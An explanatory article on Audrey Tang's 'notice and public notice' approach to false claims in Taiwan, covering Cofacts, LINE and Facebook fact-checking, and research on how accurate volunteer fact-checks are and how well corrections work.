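# Audrey Tang on Cofacts and "notice and public notice": correcting false claims without removing them

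## What Tang means by "notice and public notice"

"Notice and public notice" is Audrey Tang's name for a way of answering false claims online without removing them. Users flag a message that looks wrong, independent fact-checkers assess it, and their finding is made public, attached to the message where a platform can do that. The phrase plays on "notice and takedown", the rule that a platform removes unlawful or false content once it has been told about it.

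Tang is a programmer who came into government from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a decentralised Taiwanese community of volunteers who build open-source civic tools. The cabinet made Tang a minister without portfolio in August 2016, which Focus Taiwan reported as a "bold" move. Tang became Minister of Digital Affairs in 2022, as Tang recalls on SayIt (2025), a public archive of Tang's interviews and meetings. Tang is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador and spoke in that role in Madrid in May 2026. GovInsider's *Taiwan's first digital minister on building a trustworthy public system* covers that appearance.

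Tang is most concerned about rumours that spread on LINE, Taiwan's dominant messaging app. Han (2018) describes the problem in *Line is another chat app rife with spam, scams, and bad information*. Search engines can find public Facebook posts but not messages in private LINE groups, so journalists and fact-checkers learn what is circulating there only when a member shares it. In a May 2019 *Q&A* with the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom organisation, Tang compares an encrypted channel to a closed room, where a rumour can mutate into something more potent before anyone outside sees it. Unless the state or the company reads private chats, any remedy has to start with a recipient who chooses to share the message.

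### What counts, and why nothing comes down

Tang uses "disinformation" narrowly to mean an intentional untruth that harms the public or the democratic system. Harm to a minister's image does not count. "That's just good journalism," Tang told CPJ. In a November 2019 conversation on SayIt, Tang said that the definition builds on existing law and that courts still decide whether intent and harm have been proven.

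The flagging system covers more than disinformation in Tang's sense, because neither the people who forward a rumour nor the fact-checkers have to show that its author meant harm. The Taiwan FactCheck Center, the non-profit organisation whose reports Tang cites most often, has published its criteria in its *查核準則及說明* (standards for checking). The centre looks for claims about important public matters, prefers those that have spread widely and could do the most damage, and does not check opinions. The criteria do not include intent, so a verdict of "false" from the centre applies only to the claim and does not establish disinformation in Tang's sense.

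Tang's case against removal starts with the martial law that Taiwan lifted in 1987 and the censors that Tang's parents, both journalists, had to answer to. In the full transcript of the CPJ interview, on SayIt, Tang also traces notice and takedown to copyright enforcement and recalls a more recent precedent. When Taiwanese legislators considered blocking foreign piracy sites, callers flooded their offices, and popular websites, including Tang's own, went dark in protest. Officials also looked at NetzDG, the German law that makes large platforms responsible for policing hateful content. Tang gave two reasons for not following it. The law deals with hate speech, not intentional untruth, and platforms under such a duty tend to delete too much.

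Tang says in another conversation on SayIt that some academics and politicians argued for takedown, "but we did not choose that option". That choice did not cover election advertising, which Tang told CPJ in the same interview would fall under much stricter rules.

### From a flag to a finding

The process Tang described in May 2019 begins when a LINE user doubts a message and forwards it to a bot. The most popular bot at the time was Cofacts, a chatbot and open database that g0v volunteers had started in 2016. When enough people have flagged the same message, it appears in a public database of trending rumours. Tang thinks this step offers some protection even before anyone checks the rumour, because people can search for it and discuss it openly.

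Professional fact-checkers at the Taiwan FactCheck Center then choose from trending claims, consult the original sources and publish a report. The centre's standards require at least three people, including a supervisor, to review each report before publication. Finally, platforms use the finding to decide what to show their users.

The state supplies material for this process but has no vote in it. Tang said in November 2019 that ministries give fact-checkers and journalists their own account of the facts, and the journalists weigh it against other sources, on the principle that "a minister's words should not be worth more than a journalist's". The platforms take part under a self-regulation pact. Tang listed its signatories as Facebook, Google, LINE, Yahoo and PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board. So the "mandatory banner" on disputed posts that Tang mentions on SayIt is mandatory for the person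 looking at the post, and Tang describes it in the same sentence as self-regulation by the companies.

### The junk-mail comparison

Tang usually explains the approach by comparing it to reporting email spam. In the early 2000s, mail providers added a button for marking a message as spam. Pressing it contributes the message's signature to a shared system such as Spamhaus, an international project that tracks spammers. Once enough reports point to one sender, that sender's later messages are delivered to the junk folder instead of the inbox. The system deletes no messages and inspects private mail only with the recipient's consent.

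The comparison with spam filtering works well for consent and continued access but poorly for what gets judged. Spam filters check who is sending, how many copies go out and whether new messages match a known pattern. Tang made this point in November 2019, saying that a royal who really needed help with a bank transfer could send the same words as a fraudster, and that the inauthentic sender and the mass mailing mark the fraud. A fact-checker, however, has to decide whether a statement is true, and the person who sent it is often an aunt or a former classmate who believes it.

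Fact-checking is also much slower. Software can match a signature at once, whereas Tang estimated in the CPJ interview that a fact-check takes about a day. A junk folder catches mail before the recipient reads it, but nothing in the LINE arrangement does the same for messages.

### Warnings on Facebook, answers on LINE

Tang applies one name to two different services. On Facebook, the notice reaches people who never asked for it. Posts that fact-checkers have found false carry a warning that links to their report. Facebook also demotes these posts, so fewer people see them in their feeds, but does not delete them. In SayIt's *2019 12 02 interview with schweizer radio und fern* (2019), a conversation with the Swiss public broadcaster, Tang said a user might have to scroll for two hours to see such a post, though anyone who looked for it would find it. Tang's figures for the effect vary, and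 Tang offered no data for them. In May 2019 Tang relayed an estimate from Facebook that reach could fall to less than a fifth, and by December the figure was less than a tenth.

On LINE, the answer goes to the person who asks. Tang had told CPJ that by June LINE would build in a way for users to report a message by pressing and holding it. A LINE spokesperson corrected this by phone, telling CPJ that the company was working with four fact-checking groups (Cofacts, MyGoPen, the Taiwan FactCheck Center and Rumor & Truth) to build an official account into which users could paste questionable text. Such an account helps only users who know about it, add it as a contact and copy the text across, whereas a built-in reporting option would be available on every message.

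The account opened in July 2019. If the database has an answer, the account sends it to the user, and if not, it offers to forward the message to the fact-checkers. Early users who pasted only a headline or a web address often got a reply saying they had given too little information. LINE's description, quoted by the Cofacts volunteer vanillam, also mentions a website listing checks in progress and completed. In November, Hung (2019) explained the software at a developers' conference in *How Machine Learning helps LINE Fact Checker*.

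Cofacts ran a bot and a dashboard of trending rumours before LINE did. On SayIt, Tang calls Cofacts a "civil society prototype" that "basically inspired" LINE's version.

LINE users must ask for corrections, except in group chats, which some bots can join. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳「請檢查組員中有沒有下列七個假好友* (2021), a report on a rumour that such bots were spying on conversations, explained that Cofacts and two similar services compare what members post with a database and reply when they find a match. One member who adds the bot brings corrections to the whole group. Elsewhere, only the person who asked sees the correction unless they forward it. PTS, Taiwan's public broadcaster, reported that only 25 percent of the public had passed on corrected information.

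### The earthquake rumour

On 18 April 2019 a magnitude 6.1 earthquake struck Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast. The shaking reached intensity 7, the top of Taiwan's scale. A message soon spread on messaging apps claiming that an international convention lets neighbouring countries send in rescuers without consent once an earthquake passes level 7, and that the authorities had announced only a 7 because they feared China would use the rule as a pretext to enter Taiwan. The rumour confused magnitude with intensity. In retelling it to CPJ, Tang left out its claim that the government had lied about the quake.

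The Taiwan FactCheck Center responded with *【錯誤】網傳「國際公約規範,當發生重大災害,鄰國可不經受災國之同意便入境救援」?*, whose title opens with the verdict, "false". Its fact-checkers searched the foreign ministry's treaty database and found two relevant agreements, one with Japan and one with California's emergency services office. Both provide for mutual help, but neither allows entry without consent. Legal scholars at three Taiwanese universities knew of no convention that allows it. One added that specialists in international law are still debating relief without consent.

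The finding then reached LINE through Cofacts. A volunteer with the user name Zzzz marked the rumour as misinformation, summarised the centre's two main points and linked to the report. Another volunteer, Michael_LI, answered the same rumour with a check by Rumor & Truth. Anyone who forwarded the message to the bot could now get a reply with a source.

Facebook's part of the example was still a plan when Tang described it. In CPJ's edited text, Facebook "promises, by June" to act on such findings, while in the transcript Tang says only "we expect". Tang said of the motive behind the rumour, "God knows why they spread this message".

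### The Hong Kong photograph

By the end of that year, Tang had an example of Facebook acting on a false claim. On 26 August 2019, Reuters uploaded a photograph from the Hong Kong protests with a caption that identified "a teenage extradition bill protester" at a march for democracy and political reform. In November, the picture appeared in an article claiming that Hong Kong "rioters" were paid, and were offered up to 20 million for killing police. The new caption said the teenager was a 13-year-old thug who had bought a new iPhone, a game console and brand-name trainers with his earnings from several riots, and who planned to bring in his younger brother.

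The investigation is in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網站文章「香港暴徒的酬勞曝光:『殺警』最高給2000萬!」?*. The centre found the Reuters original through a reverse image search. The story of the paid 13-year-old came from an unsourced report published on 25 September in *Wen Wei Po*, a pro-Beijing newspaper in Hong Kong. A recruitment poster in the article, supposedly made by protesters, had a web address spelled in mainland China's romanisation of Mandarin. A Hongkonger would have spelled out the Cantonese pronunciation.

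The earliest copy of the article that the centre found was posted on 13 November 2019 by Chang'an Jian ("Chang'an Sword"), the official account of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission. Tang regularly says the post was on Weibo, for instance on SayIt, but the centre's report documents it on WeChat, under the same account name.

Tang is the only source for what Facebook users saw. In one version, on SayIt, Tang says that everyone who had seen the false caption now saw a notice that the Taiwan FactCheck Center disputed it and that the Chang'an Jian account was behind it. They could still share the post, "but you share it with a very different frame". The wording of the notice varies between Tang's versions, so its gist is more reliable than any exact text. Tang also says on SayIt that the same finding went back to users through Cofacts, and that nobody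 took anything down.

The fact-checkers had traced the claim to an organ of the Chinese state, which is likely the strongest evidence of intent this method can produce. Even so, Tang says on SayIt that the aim was probably to neutralise Hong Kong as an issue in Taiwan's presidential election, but "I cannot confirm that it's their true intention".

### The ministries' own rebuttals

Tang often describes notice and public notice alongside a separate government programme, and the two are easy to confuse. Since about the spring of 2019, each ministry has had a team of at least five people that answers rumours about the ministry's own work, with a target of 60 minutes. Tang told CPJ that the government kept a scorecard, on which the interior ministry averaged about 60 minutes and the health ministry about 70, and that after six hours, roughly one news cycle, it was hopeless to reply. By December,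 Tang was giving the formal deadline as two hours and the usual time as one.

The replies are meant to be funny. One rumour was that people who permed their hair several times a week would be fined a million dollars. The government replied with a card that showed the premier as a young man with a full head of hair and promised that, although he was now bald, he would not punish people with hair. The small print explained the real rule, which was about labelling hair products. In the podcast *Digital Democracy and Civic Tech in Taiwan* (East Asia Hotspots, 2020), Tang said that ministries hired professional comedians for this because both takedowns and stern press releases made people angrier.

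These cards are official speech. "Our clarifications are not fact-checks," Tang told the Swiss interviewer, and described them as the administration's piece of the puzzle. The distinction is less clear to someone using a phone. Ministries learn of many rumours from the same public flags that the fact-checkers use. When LINE launched its account, it also linked to the cabinet's clarification page, so a user could find the government's version and an independent finding in one place.

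### What Tang says now

Tang has continued to divide the work between civil society and government. In SayIt's *2024 11 07 interview on information integrity* (2024), Tang calls the main repository of trending manipulation a common good, which is why civil society maintains it. In an undated SayIt conversation, recent enough to mention that Cofacts drafts clarifications with generative AI, Tang repeats the comparison with Spamhaus and insists that government does not play a "disinformation oversight" role.

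Tang's emphasis has since shifted, though. In TaiwanPlus' *Audrey Tang on Rebuilding Trust in the Digital Age* (July 2025), Tang advocated "pro-social media", platforms designed to reward nuance and bridge political divides. These would change what people see before any fact-checker is involved. A year later, in SayIt's *2026-07-29 NHK Interview* (2026), the Japanese broadcaster NHK asked why an internet full of fake news had become so hard to trust. Tang pointed to the early protocols, whose designers had put quick adoption ahead of security.

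## How Cofacts works and how well it performs

Cofacts, which Tang credits with inspiring LINE's own fact-checking account, began at a g0v hackathon at the end of 2016. Ballısoy (2026), in *Kalabalık doğrularsa*, recounts that the programmer Johnson Liang had seen the dashboard of MyGoPen, an older fact-checking service, fill up with hundreds of messages asking the same question. Someone had to answer each one by hand. Liang's first bot automated the replies by adding words such as "debunk" to a user's message, searching the web and returning the top results, but these often came from content farms, as Liang and the co-founder Billion Lee told Stempeck (2023) in *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts*. The team then recruited volunteers to write the answers, and the service went online in March 2017.

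### One forwarded message

The anthropologist Mei-chun Lee, who followed Cofacts closely from about 2017, describes a typical exchange in the preprint of *Checking Facts by a Bot*. A message in one of Lee's chat groups warned that California was about to legalise recreational marijuana and that shops would sell it in sweets marked only "THC". Anyone who took the sweets to Singapore, Malaysia or the Philippines would supposedly face execution as a drug dealer. Lee forwarded the message to the bot, the same way one would forward it to a friend.

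The bot searched its database for similar text and offered two close matches. Lee picked one that was almost identical but named Canada instead of California. Two volunteers had answered it, one choosing the label "contains misinformation" and the other "not related to fact-checking". Lee opened the first reply, which had 169 thumbs-up and four disappointed faces. In it, the volunteer explained that Canadian shops need government permission to sell marijuana and that ordinary supermarkets do not stock food containing it, and linked to a source. The bot then advised Lee to read the other reply as well, asked whether the answer had helped, and suggested forwarding it to the group where the rumour had appeared. The answer was about Canadian law, so Lee still had to judge how much of it applied to California.

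If nothing matches, the user can submit the message to a public website, where anyone who registers can answer it. A volunteer picks one of four labels (true information, misinformation, personal opinion, or not related to fact-checking), writes an explanation of up to 140 characters and adds links. The team introduced the opinion label in August 2017 because volunteers kept finding messages they disagreed with but could not disprove. For these, they link to other viewpoints instead of evidence. Lee's first reply, to a video that supposedly showed Korean restaurants making vegetables out of chemicals, took about twenty minutes. A web search turned up a news story that had used the same footage to introduce Japanese food models.

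Once someone posts a reply, the bot can notify everyone who sent in that message, and anyone who sends it later gets the stored answer within seconds. According to Ballısoy, Cofacts received more than 46,000 messages in three months of 2018 and answered 35,180 of them this way. Billion Lee says in *The Bot Fighting Disinformation* (2022) that the bot responds only to non-political hoaxes in group chats.

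Most readers reach Cofacts through its website rather than the LINE bot. When Stempeck interviewed the founders in mid-2022, more than 500,000 people a month were using the website, compared with about 57,000 using LINE. A rumour that started in private chats therefore gets a public answer that a search engine can find.

### Several answers instead of a verdict

Cofacts tells its users, "We do not believe in an omnipotent judge." Liang calls the service a "Wikipedia of online rumors", but each volunteer writes a separate reply instead of editing a shared text, and readers vote on the replies. Liang reasons that people believe rumours partly because a closed chat keeps other views out, so the remedy is to let those views in. A weak reply can stay up as long as someone can post a better one and readers can vote the better one to the top.

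People who forward a rumour to Cofacts often get only one volunteer's judgement, even though the site presents itself as a place for comparing several. In *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, Zhao and Naaman (2023) looked at 643 Cofacts requests that professional fact-checkers had also covered. About 61 percent had one answer and 28 percent had two. In 615 of the 643 requests, all the true-or-false labels agreed.

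Taiwan's professional fact-checkers do give verdicts. Su and Li, in *Three Musketeers against Mis/disinformation* (2023), interviewed eight people from Cofacts, the Taiwan FactCheck Center and MyGoPen, and found that the three groups have different ideas of what a fact is. The Taiwan FactCheck Center treats facts as what reporters uncover through research. Its eight full-time employees produced thirty to forty articles a month. MyGoPen, which an engineer started to help his mother-in-law recognise scams, focuses on protecting people from any kind of deception. It received about 2,000 enquiries a day in 2020. Cofacts treats facts as the outcome of public discussion.

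| | Cofacts | Taiwan FactCheck Center | MyGoPen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Any registered user | Trained journalists | A small paid staff |
| What the reader gets | One or more replies, with votes | A reviewed report with a verdict | A report or a direct answer |
| Legal form | Volunteer project, with an association since 2023 | Non-profit organisation | Company |
| Income | Donations and occasional grants | Foundations, grants and partnerships | Partnerships, content licensing and donations |
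| Certified by the International Fact-Checking Network | No | Yes, since 2018 | Yes, since 2020 |

The International Fact-Checking Network certifies organisations with paid staff and set procedures, and Cofacts has neither. In 2022 its founders were still trying to qualify, partly because membership would bring in money. Chen (2026), in *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management*, sees Cofacts' lack of a verdict as both a democratic strength and a weakness, because nobody there guarantees that an answer is right. Professional verdicts are disputed too. Chen notes that people online often question the Taiwan FactCheck Center's impartiality, and that the centre has repeatedly had to explain itself.

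### Tang's support, and the state's distance

Tang has supported Cofacts mainly by promoting it. In a talk on SayIt, Tang calls it a "brilliant idea" from g0v. Elsewhere Tang compares it to Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections.

Before joining the cabinet, Tang sat on the committee that revised Taiwan's basic curriculum. The new version, which took effect in 2019, replaced media "literacy" with media "competence" because pupils produce information as well as consume it. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with Yedioth Ahronoth*, an Israeli newspaper, Tang said that junior high school pupils should be free to fact-check presidential candidates during a debate and report mistakes to Cofacts. Tang also said "we found" that checking claims protects people against polarisation more than the finished report does, but did not name a study.

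Zhao and Naaman go further and call Cofacts one of the most prominent outcomes of "government-civil collaboration". They offer no evidence of a government role in it, and they trace the project to g0v in their own description of the data. Chen says instead that Cofacts deliberately keeps its distance from state information policy, and the record supports this. Liang proposed the project at a volunteer hackathon, a g0v grant helped pay for building it, and Tang told the Israeli interviewer that it is "not government run" and "not government funded". Billion Lee says Cofacts stays apart because it can look like an attack on free speech when governments get too involved in fighting disinformation.

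The Taiwan FactCheck Center has a similar policy. According to its donation report, it has refused money from the government and politicians since 2018. Refusing money does not rule out other ties, however. *Deciding What's True*, a law thesis (Liu, 2026), examines increasingly close relations between Taiwan's government and fact-checking organisations, and the doubts about free speech that they raise.

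### How Zhao and Naaman compared volunteers with professionals

The fullest test of Cofacts is still Zhao and Naaman's, which used data up to 2021. They collected more than 60,000 requests and 55,000 answers from Cofacts, 1,687 articles from MyGoPen and 944 from the Taiwan FactCheck Center. They then compared Cofacts with the other two on range of topics, speed, accuracy and how readers rated the writing.

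To find cases that both sides had covered, they used Jaro-Winkler similarity, which measures how closely two strings of characters resemble each other. They counted a Cofacts request and a professional article as a match if the score was at least 0.6 and the two appeared within 45 days of each other. Two native speakers checked a sample of 200 pairs. They found that 98 of the 100 pairs scoring above 0.7 were about the same thing, and that the method had wrongly rejected 37 of the 100 scoring below 0.6. The sample had no pairs between 0.6 and 0.7, so the reliability of those matches is less certain.

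The procedure matched 46.4 percent of the professional articles but only 2.4 percent of Cofacts' fact-checks. The study's findings about accuracy cover only the matched items. About 10 percent of Cofacts' items on COVID-19 had a professional match, compared with 1.8 percent of those on politics and parties. Zhao and Naaman conclude that professionals tend to cover subjects that need expertise, while volunteers tend to cover fraud and local politics, though two of their three methods showed no significant difference in the overall mix of topics.

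**Speed.** In 879 matched cases, no professional had published a check before someone asked Cofacts. Zhao and Naaman write that Cofacts answered first in 754 of these, or 86 percent. Their table, which counts by day, shows Cofacts earlier in 618 cases (70 percent), the professionals earlier in 65, and both answering on the same day in 196. The two counts probably differ because Cofacts was a few hours ahead in many of the same-day cases.

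The comparison favours Cofacts because it measures response time from when a user asks Cofacts about a rumour, and the professionals may not have heard of the rumour by then. It also leaves out 897 matched pairs in which the professionals had published before anyone asked. Across the study, about 14 percent of the volunteers' replies came within an hour of the request, and about 44 percent took more than a day. The professionals did relatively better on rumours that neither side answered within 24 hours, which may have been harder.

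**Accuracy.** The best-known result is that Cofacts agreed with the professionals 98.8 percent of the time. To get there, Zhao and Naaman took the professional verdict as correct, kept only clear labels of true or false, and used the majority label where a request had several answers. They also removed cases that professionals had checked first, since a volunteer could have copied the answer. That left 321 cases:

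| | Professionals: true | Professionals: false |
|---|---|---|
| **Cofacts: true** | 12 | 4 |
| **Cofacts: false** | 0 | 305 |

Cofacts and the professionals agreed in 317 cases, or 98.8 percent. But the professionals had found 309 of the claims false, so a volunteer who always answered "false" would have scored 96.3 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was about 91.7 percent given how often each side said "false". Cofacts had a kappa of about 0.85, meaning its agreement was about 85 percent of the way from that level to perfect agreement. That is still strong, but the figure depends on very few true claims.

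In all four disagreements, Cofacts had accepted a claim that the professionals rejected, but none came from an outright mistake. In one, volunteers and professionals were both right about a haze warning when they answered, but they answered at different times. In another, a volunteer confirmed that a new medical technology was on the market, while MyGoPen had found that a particular hospital did not have it.

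The result is also weaker evidence about a crowd than it seems, because one account wrote 222 of the 363 volunteer answers in this part of the study.

Seven Taiwanese graduate students read fact-checks of 40 false stories without knowing who had written each fact-check. For each story, a student saw either the Cofacts version or the professional one and scored it from 1 to 5.

| | Cofacts | Professionals |
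|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | 3.79 | 4.16 |
| Clarity | 4.24 | 4.01 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.83 | 4.14 |

Zhao and Naaman call these differences significant but small. Their test treats the 280 ratings as independent, although only seven people gave them, so it probably overstates the certainty. The students came from a prestigious university, as Zhao and Naaman acknowledge, and don't represent well the older relatives whom many volunteers hope to reach. The sample also left out replies that only linked to a professional report, which are a large part of what Cofacts sends people. A high score for persuasiveness also does not show that a reply changed anyone's mind.

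### A small crowd that leans on professionals

By 2021, 1,823 people had answered at least one request on Cofacts, but about 1,100 of them had done so only once. One account wrote about 48 percent of all replies and eight others wrote another 32.6 percent, so Cofacts depended on nine accounts for about four-fifths of its output. Those nine were also faster, with about 40 percent of their replies taking more than a day, compared with 61 percent of everyone else's. The less active volunteers still replied sooner than professional fact-checkers in more than 80 percent of the cases that no professional had already checked.

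Cofacts also depends on professional fact-checkers. In the 897 matched pairs where a professional check already existed, volunteers answered with a link to it 454 times, or about half. The median wait for an answer was 17 minutes when professionals had already checked the claim, and about 12 hours longer when they never did. Zhao and Naaman compare the professionals to manufacturers of knowledge and the volunteers to its distributors. Reusing professional checks brings scarce expertise to more people, but it also makes Cofacts vulnerable to cuts in professional work. In late 2025, the head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center warned that its contract with Meta could end in January 2026, according to the Taipei Times' *Fact-checker ‘in crisis’ as Meta withdraws funding* (2025).

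The number of active volunteers remains small. Chen, using Cofacts' own figures from 2025, reports about 250 new messages a week from some 210 users, with 12 editors answering them. At a meetup that Mei-chun Lee attended in November 2017, 18 volunteers dealt with 123 rumours in one afternoon, about half the number of messages that now arrive in a week. Cofacts has tried points, titles and small payments to keep people writing. Professionals are stretched too. The founders told Stempeck that at least one newsroom had asked to forward all its incoming disinformation to Cofacts.

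Cofacts is short of money because it carries no advertising and charges no fees. Donations and occasional grants cover its costs, and in 2023 the core team set up the Taiwan Facts & Technology Association to make fundraising easier. In 2022, the founders said they had taken no money from the big platforms, but that LINE had given them a premium account and free notifications. Chen finds that LINE has no influence over what volunteers write. LINE could still make the service much harder to run by withdrawing those features.

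### The risk of manipulation

Cofacts does not screen its editors. The team admitted in 2018 that it had no solution if malicious users or bots took over. The incidents that Mei-chun Lee records were minor. In May 2019, someone flooded one hoax with spam replies, and the team was still debating what to do when readers voted a better answer to the top. Early in 2020, the team removed a reply in which a volunteer swore at users and checked nothing. It then published a procedure for removals, but did not define what it would remove. So Cofacts does take some things down, although these were volunteers' replies and not the rumours.

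Liang's last resort is the open code and data, which others could copy to start again if Cofacts became corrupt. Voting offers less protection when few people take part, and a dozen coordinated accounts would match the number of editors active in a week.

Volunteers sometimes judge claims about their own community. One message described the organisation behind g0v's grants as sympathetic to the Democratic Progressive Party, which was then in government. A volunteer with the user name 給我一隻麥 labelled it misinformation, replied that people from both political camps had helped to found g0v, and cited Cofacts' own report on its first two years. Readers can see the label and sources and add a rival reply, but no independent editor reviews the volunteer's reply.

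### Correcting one's parents

Many volunteers came to Cofacts because of rumours in their family chats. In the preprint of *Checking Facts by a Bot*, one volunteer describes the bot as a way to correct parents without hurting their feelings: "I only need to forward what the bot says."

Mei-chun Lee argues that the rumours often express affection. Many end with phrases such as "share with your loved ones", and older people forward them, like the flower pictures they send each morning, to wish the family well. Replying with a label and a link addresses the claim but not the affection. Lee also doubts the volunteers' view of older people as helpless, since they edit and caption those pictures on their phones with some skill. In the preprint, Lee warns that a service built around people who are good at searching the web could widen the rift between generations, which already disagree about same-sex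 marriage, pensions and nuclear power.

The version that Lee, Boyer and colleagues (2024) published in *Current Anthropology* is more hopeful. According to its abstract, Cofacts lets younger people challenge their parents' authority, but can also create "new connections of care" and restart conversations that had broken down. Both interpretations rest on fieldwork among volunteers. They explain why people use the bot, but don't measure how often a forwarded correction helps or harms a family conversation.

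### AI on both sides

Cofacts works best when many people receive the same text, because volunteers can answer it once and the bot can reuse the answer. Generative AI threatens this reuse. In an interview published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said that persuasion no longer needs a false claim. A campaign can slant genuine news differently for each recipient, and human fact-checking does not deal with such messages. They may contain nothing false to label, and they may differ too much from one another for the database to match them.

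*China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes direct evidence that someone is using AI to write for Taiwanese readers. A post on a Chinese content farm included a stray line from a prompt that asked for the article to be rewritten in Traditional Chinese for a Taiwanese audience in no more than 500 words. The publisher deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers found it in the editing history. AI makes content easier to produce but does not guarantee an audience. Jao also cites a campaign during Taiwan's 2024 election that used AI-generated newsreaders and drew almost no engagement from ordinary users. The extra material can burden fact-checkers even when it persuades nobody, because they have to look at it before deciding that it does not matter.

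Cofacts has responded with AI tools of its own. Tang says on SayIt that the Cofacts website now shows AI-generated clarifications as soon as users flag a message. In another SayIt conversation, Tang describes language models that use earlier fact-checks to recognise an old rumour in a new form. People then get some context before professional fact-checkers start work. This could partly make up for the database working less well when a rumour is reworded.

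A newer tool, Cofacts.ai, is meant for the volunteers. Cofacts describes it on GitHub as a chat assistant in which several AI agents research a claim, verify sources and help to write a reply. In early 2026 Chen still listed it as under development, and noted that Cofacts had no built-in tools for examining images or detecting AI-generated content. Neither Tang nor the project's description gives an error rate for the AI-written answers. Zhao and Naaman's accuracy figures don't apply to those answers, because they come from replies that people wrote before 2022.

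## Does public notice protect speech and limit disinformation?

Cofacts can give accurate answers without settling whether Tang's larger argument is right. Tang holds that public notice protects speech better than removal and still limits the harm that falsehoods do. The argument has four premises:

1. A state that can remove falsehoods will be tempted to censor.
2. A notice leaves the post available, so it is not censorship.
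3. Notices arrive in time and change what people believe or share.
4. The people who issue notices are independent, and the public trusts them.

Tang needs all four. A notice that nobody reads restricts nobody's speech, but it corrects nothing either.

### The memory of martial law

Tang's appeal to the memory of martial law describes Taiwanese opinion well. In The Diplomat's *Ukraine Disinformation Fight Sounds Warning Bells for Taiwan*, the policy researcher Kao Shih-shiuan said that a formal government body devoted to disinformation would be "unwelcome, if not suicidal, politically". Billion Lee of Cofacts said that many people who suffered under martial law do not trust the government, and that open, decentralised fact-checking should appeal to them more. After the 2018 local elections, a government team proposed letting courts issue injunctions against misleading campaign advertisements.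 The judiciary objected to taking part, and the proposal failed.

A supporter of removal could answer that censorship under a dictatorship is poor evidence about removal in a democracy with independent courts. Tang's own definition of disinformation relies on those courts to judge intent and harm. But Kao pointed out that a government would use any such mechanism against domestic speech as well as Chinese operations, and that the two are often hard to separate. T.H. Schee, a former adviser to Taipei's city government, said that disinformation in 2018 came from all parties. Ministers with removal powers would therefore rule on their rivals' claims. This is a good reason not to let ministers decide, but it does not rule out removal by a court.

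The same history also counts against one part of Tang's programme, the ministries' comic rebuttals. These are government messages, and Kao said that Taiwanese people "instinctively detest the possibility of government-led propaganda".

### Banners and reach

Taiwan FactCheck Center defends labels much as Tang does. In *台灣事實查核中心如何與Meta合作* (2025), a set of answers about its work with Meta, the centre argues that censorship means blocking or deleting content, whereas fact-checking adds information and users can still read and share a labelled post.

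That defence works for the banner, because the author loses only the chance to present the claim without a contradiction beside it. The case would be different if a government ordered the label, but here the company chooses to display it.

Demotion is harder to defend this way because it takes away an audience. Tang replies that anyone can still look the post up and share it. But if demotion cuts reach to a tenth, as Tang once estimated, a post that would have had 10,000 readers gets 1,000, and the other 9,000 won't search for a post they have never heard of. Still, Facebook has to rank posts somehow, and no author has a right to a particular place in the feed. Demotion by a company restricts speech in practice, though it is not state censorship. Its fairness depends on whether users can see and challenge the decision.

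*Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), an opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, lists some safeguards in Meta's system. Meta notifies the person who posted, allows appeals, and exempts opinions and politicians' speech from fact-checking. Users still find the system confusing. The Taiwan FactCheck Center often gets letters asking it to unlock Facebook accounts that Meta blocked for reasons unrelated to fact-checking, although it has no power to do so.

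Tang acknowledged the problem in a January 2025 column, writing that large numbers of US users had complained for years about a lack of transparency and that limits on the reach of political posts had angered many Trump supporters. Tang did not call this practice, known as demotion, censorship. In 2019, Tang had described it as a way to answer falsehoods without taking them down.

Demotion may also account for much of what Facebook's notices achieved. In *The Looming Threat of the Global Disinformation Battle*, Li and Chen (2025), who have both worked for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, write that Facebook "significantly curtailed the reach" of debunked claims during Taiwan's 2020 election. They give no figures. If they are right, part of the gain came from showing the claims to fewer people, so Tang cannot credit all of it to added information. This problem does not arise with LINE, which does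 not demote claims.

### Do corrections work?

Tang said in a talk that there was evidence that everyone who had seen a clarification through the community "will never share the original disinformation again". An American scholar writing about free speech publicly asked Tang what the evidence was. The scholar also asked about a 2020 Brookings Institution report that cited data from the Taiwanese government's partnerships with LINE, Facebook and fact-checkers. According to the report, rebuttals work best within an hour and have almost no effect after about five hours. Tang does not appear to have answered either question.

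Tang comes closest to an answer on SayIt, saying that the humorous clarifications "actually went viral" and that anyone can verify this by searching for the terms and finding the clarification instead of the rumour. Those search results can't show who stopped sharing the rumour. Tang's theory, also on SayIt, is that jokes help because people who see the rumour and a funny reply on the same day tend, after a night's sleep, to associate the subject with the joke rather than the outrage. Researchers could test this, but Tang offers no test of it.

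If the five-hour figure is correct, only the ministries, with their 60-minute target, would regularly answer in time. Independent fact-checkers are slower. Tang has estimated that a professional check takes about a day, and many Cofacts replies take longer. Brookings added, however, that a rumour can recirculate for 18 months, so a late answer may still help people who receive the rumour later.

Rumours in Taiwan can return after they have been fact-checked. Chen and Ho (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that the Taiwan FactCheck Center checked claims about organ donation in April 2025 and saw similar ones return throughout the year. Hung (2026), in *Beyond debunking*, found TikTok clips claiming that workers clean solar panels with hydrochloric acid, years after a fact-check had rejected the claim. An archive of answers is useful when a rumour returns, but publishing an answer does not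 stop the rumour.

Research on fact-checking supports a much weaker claim than Tang's. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that Walter and colleagues (2020) combined 30 studies and found that fact-checks made political beliefs modestly more accurate on average (d = 0.29). This means that the average belief of people who saw a fact-check was 0.29 standard deviations more accurate than that of people who did not, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw a fact-check would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The figure does not measure effects on sharing.

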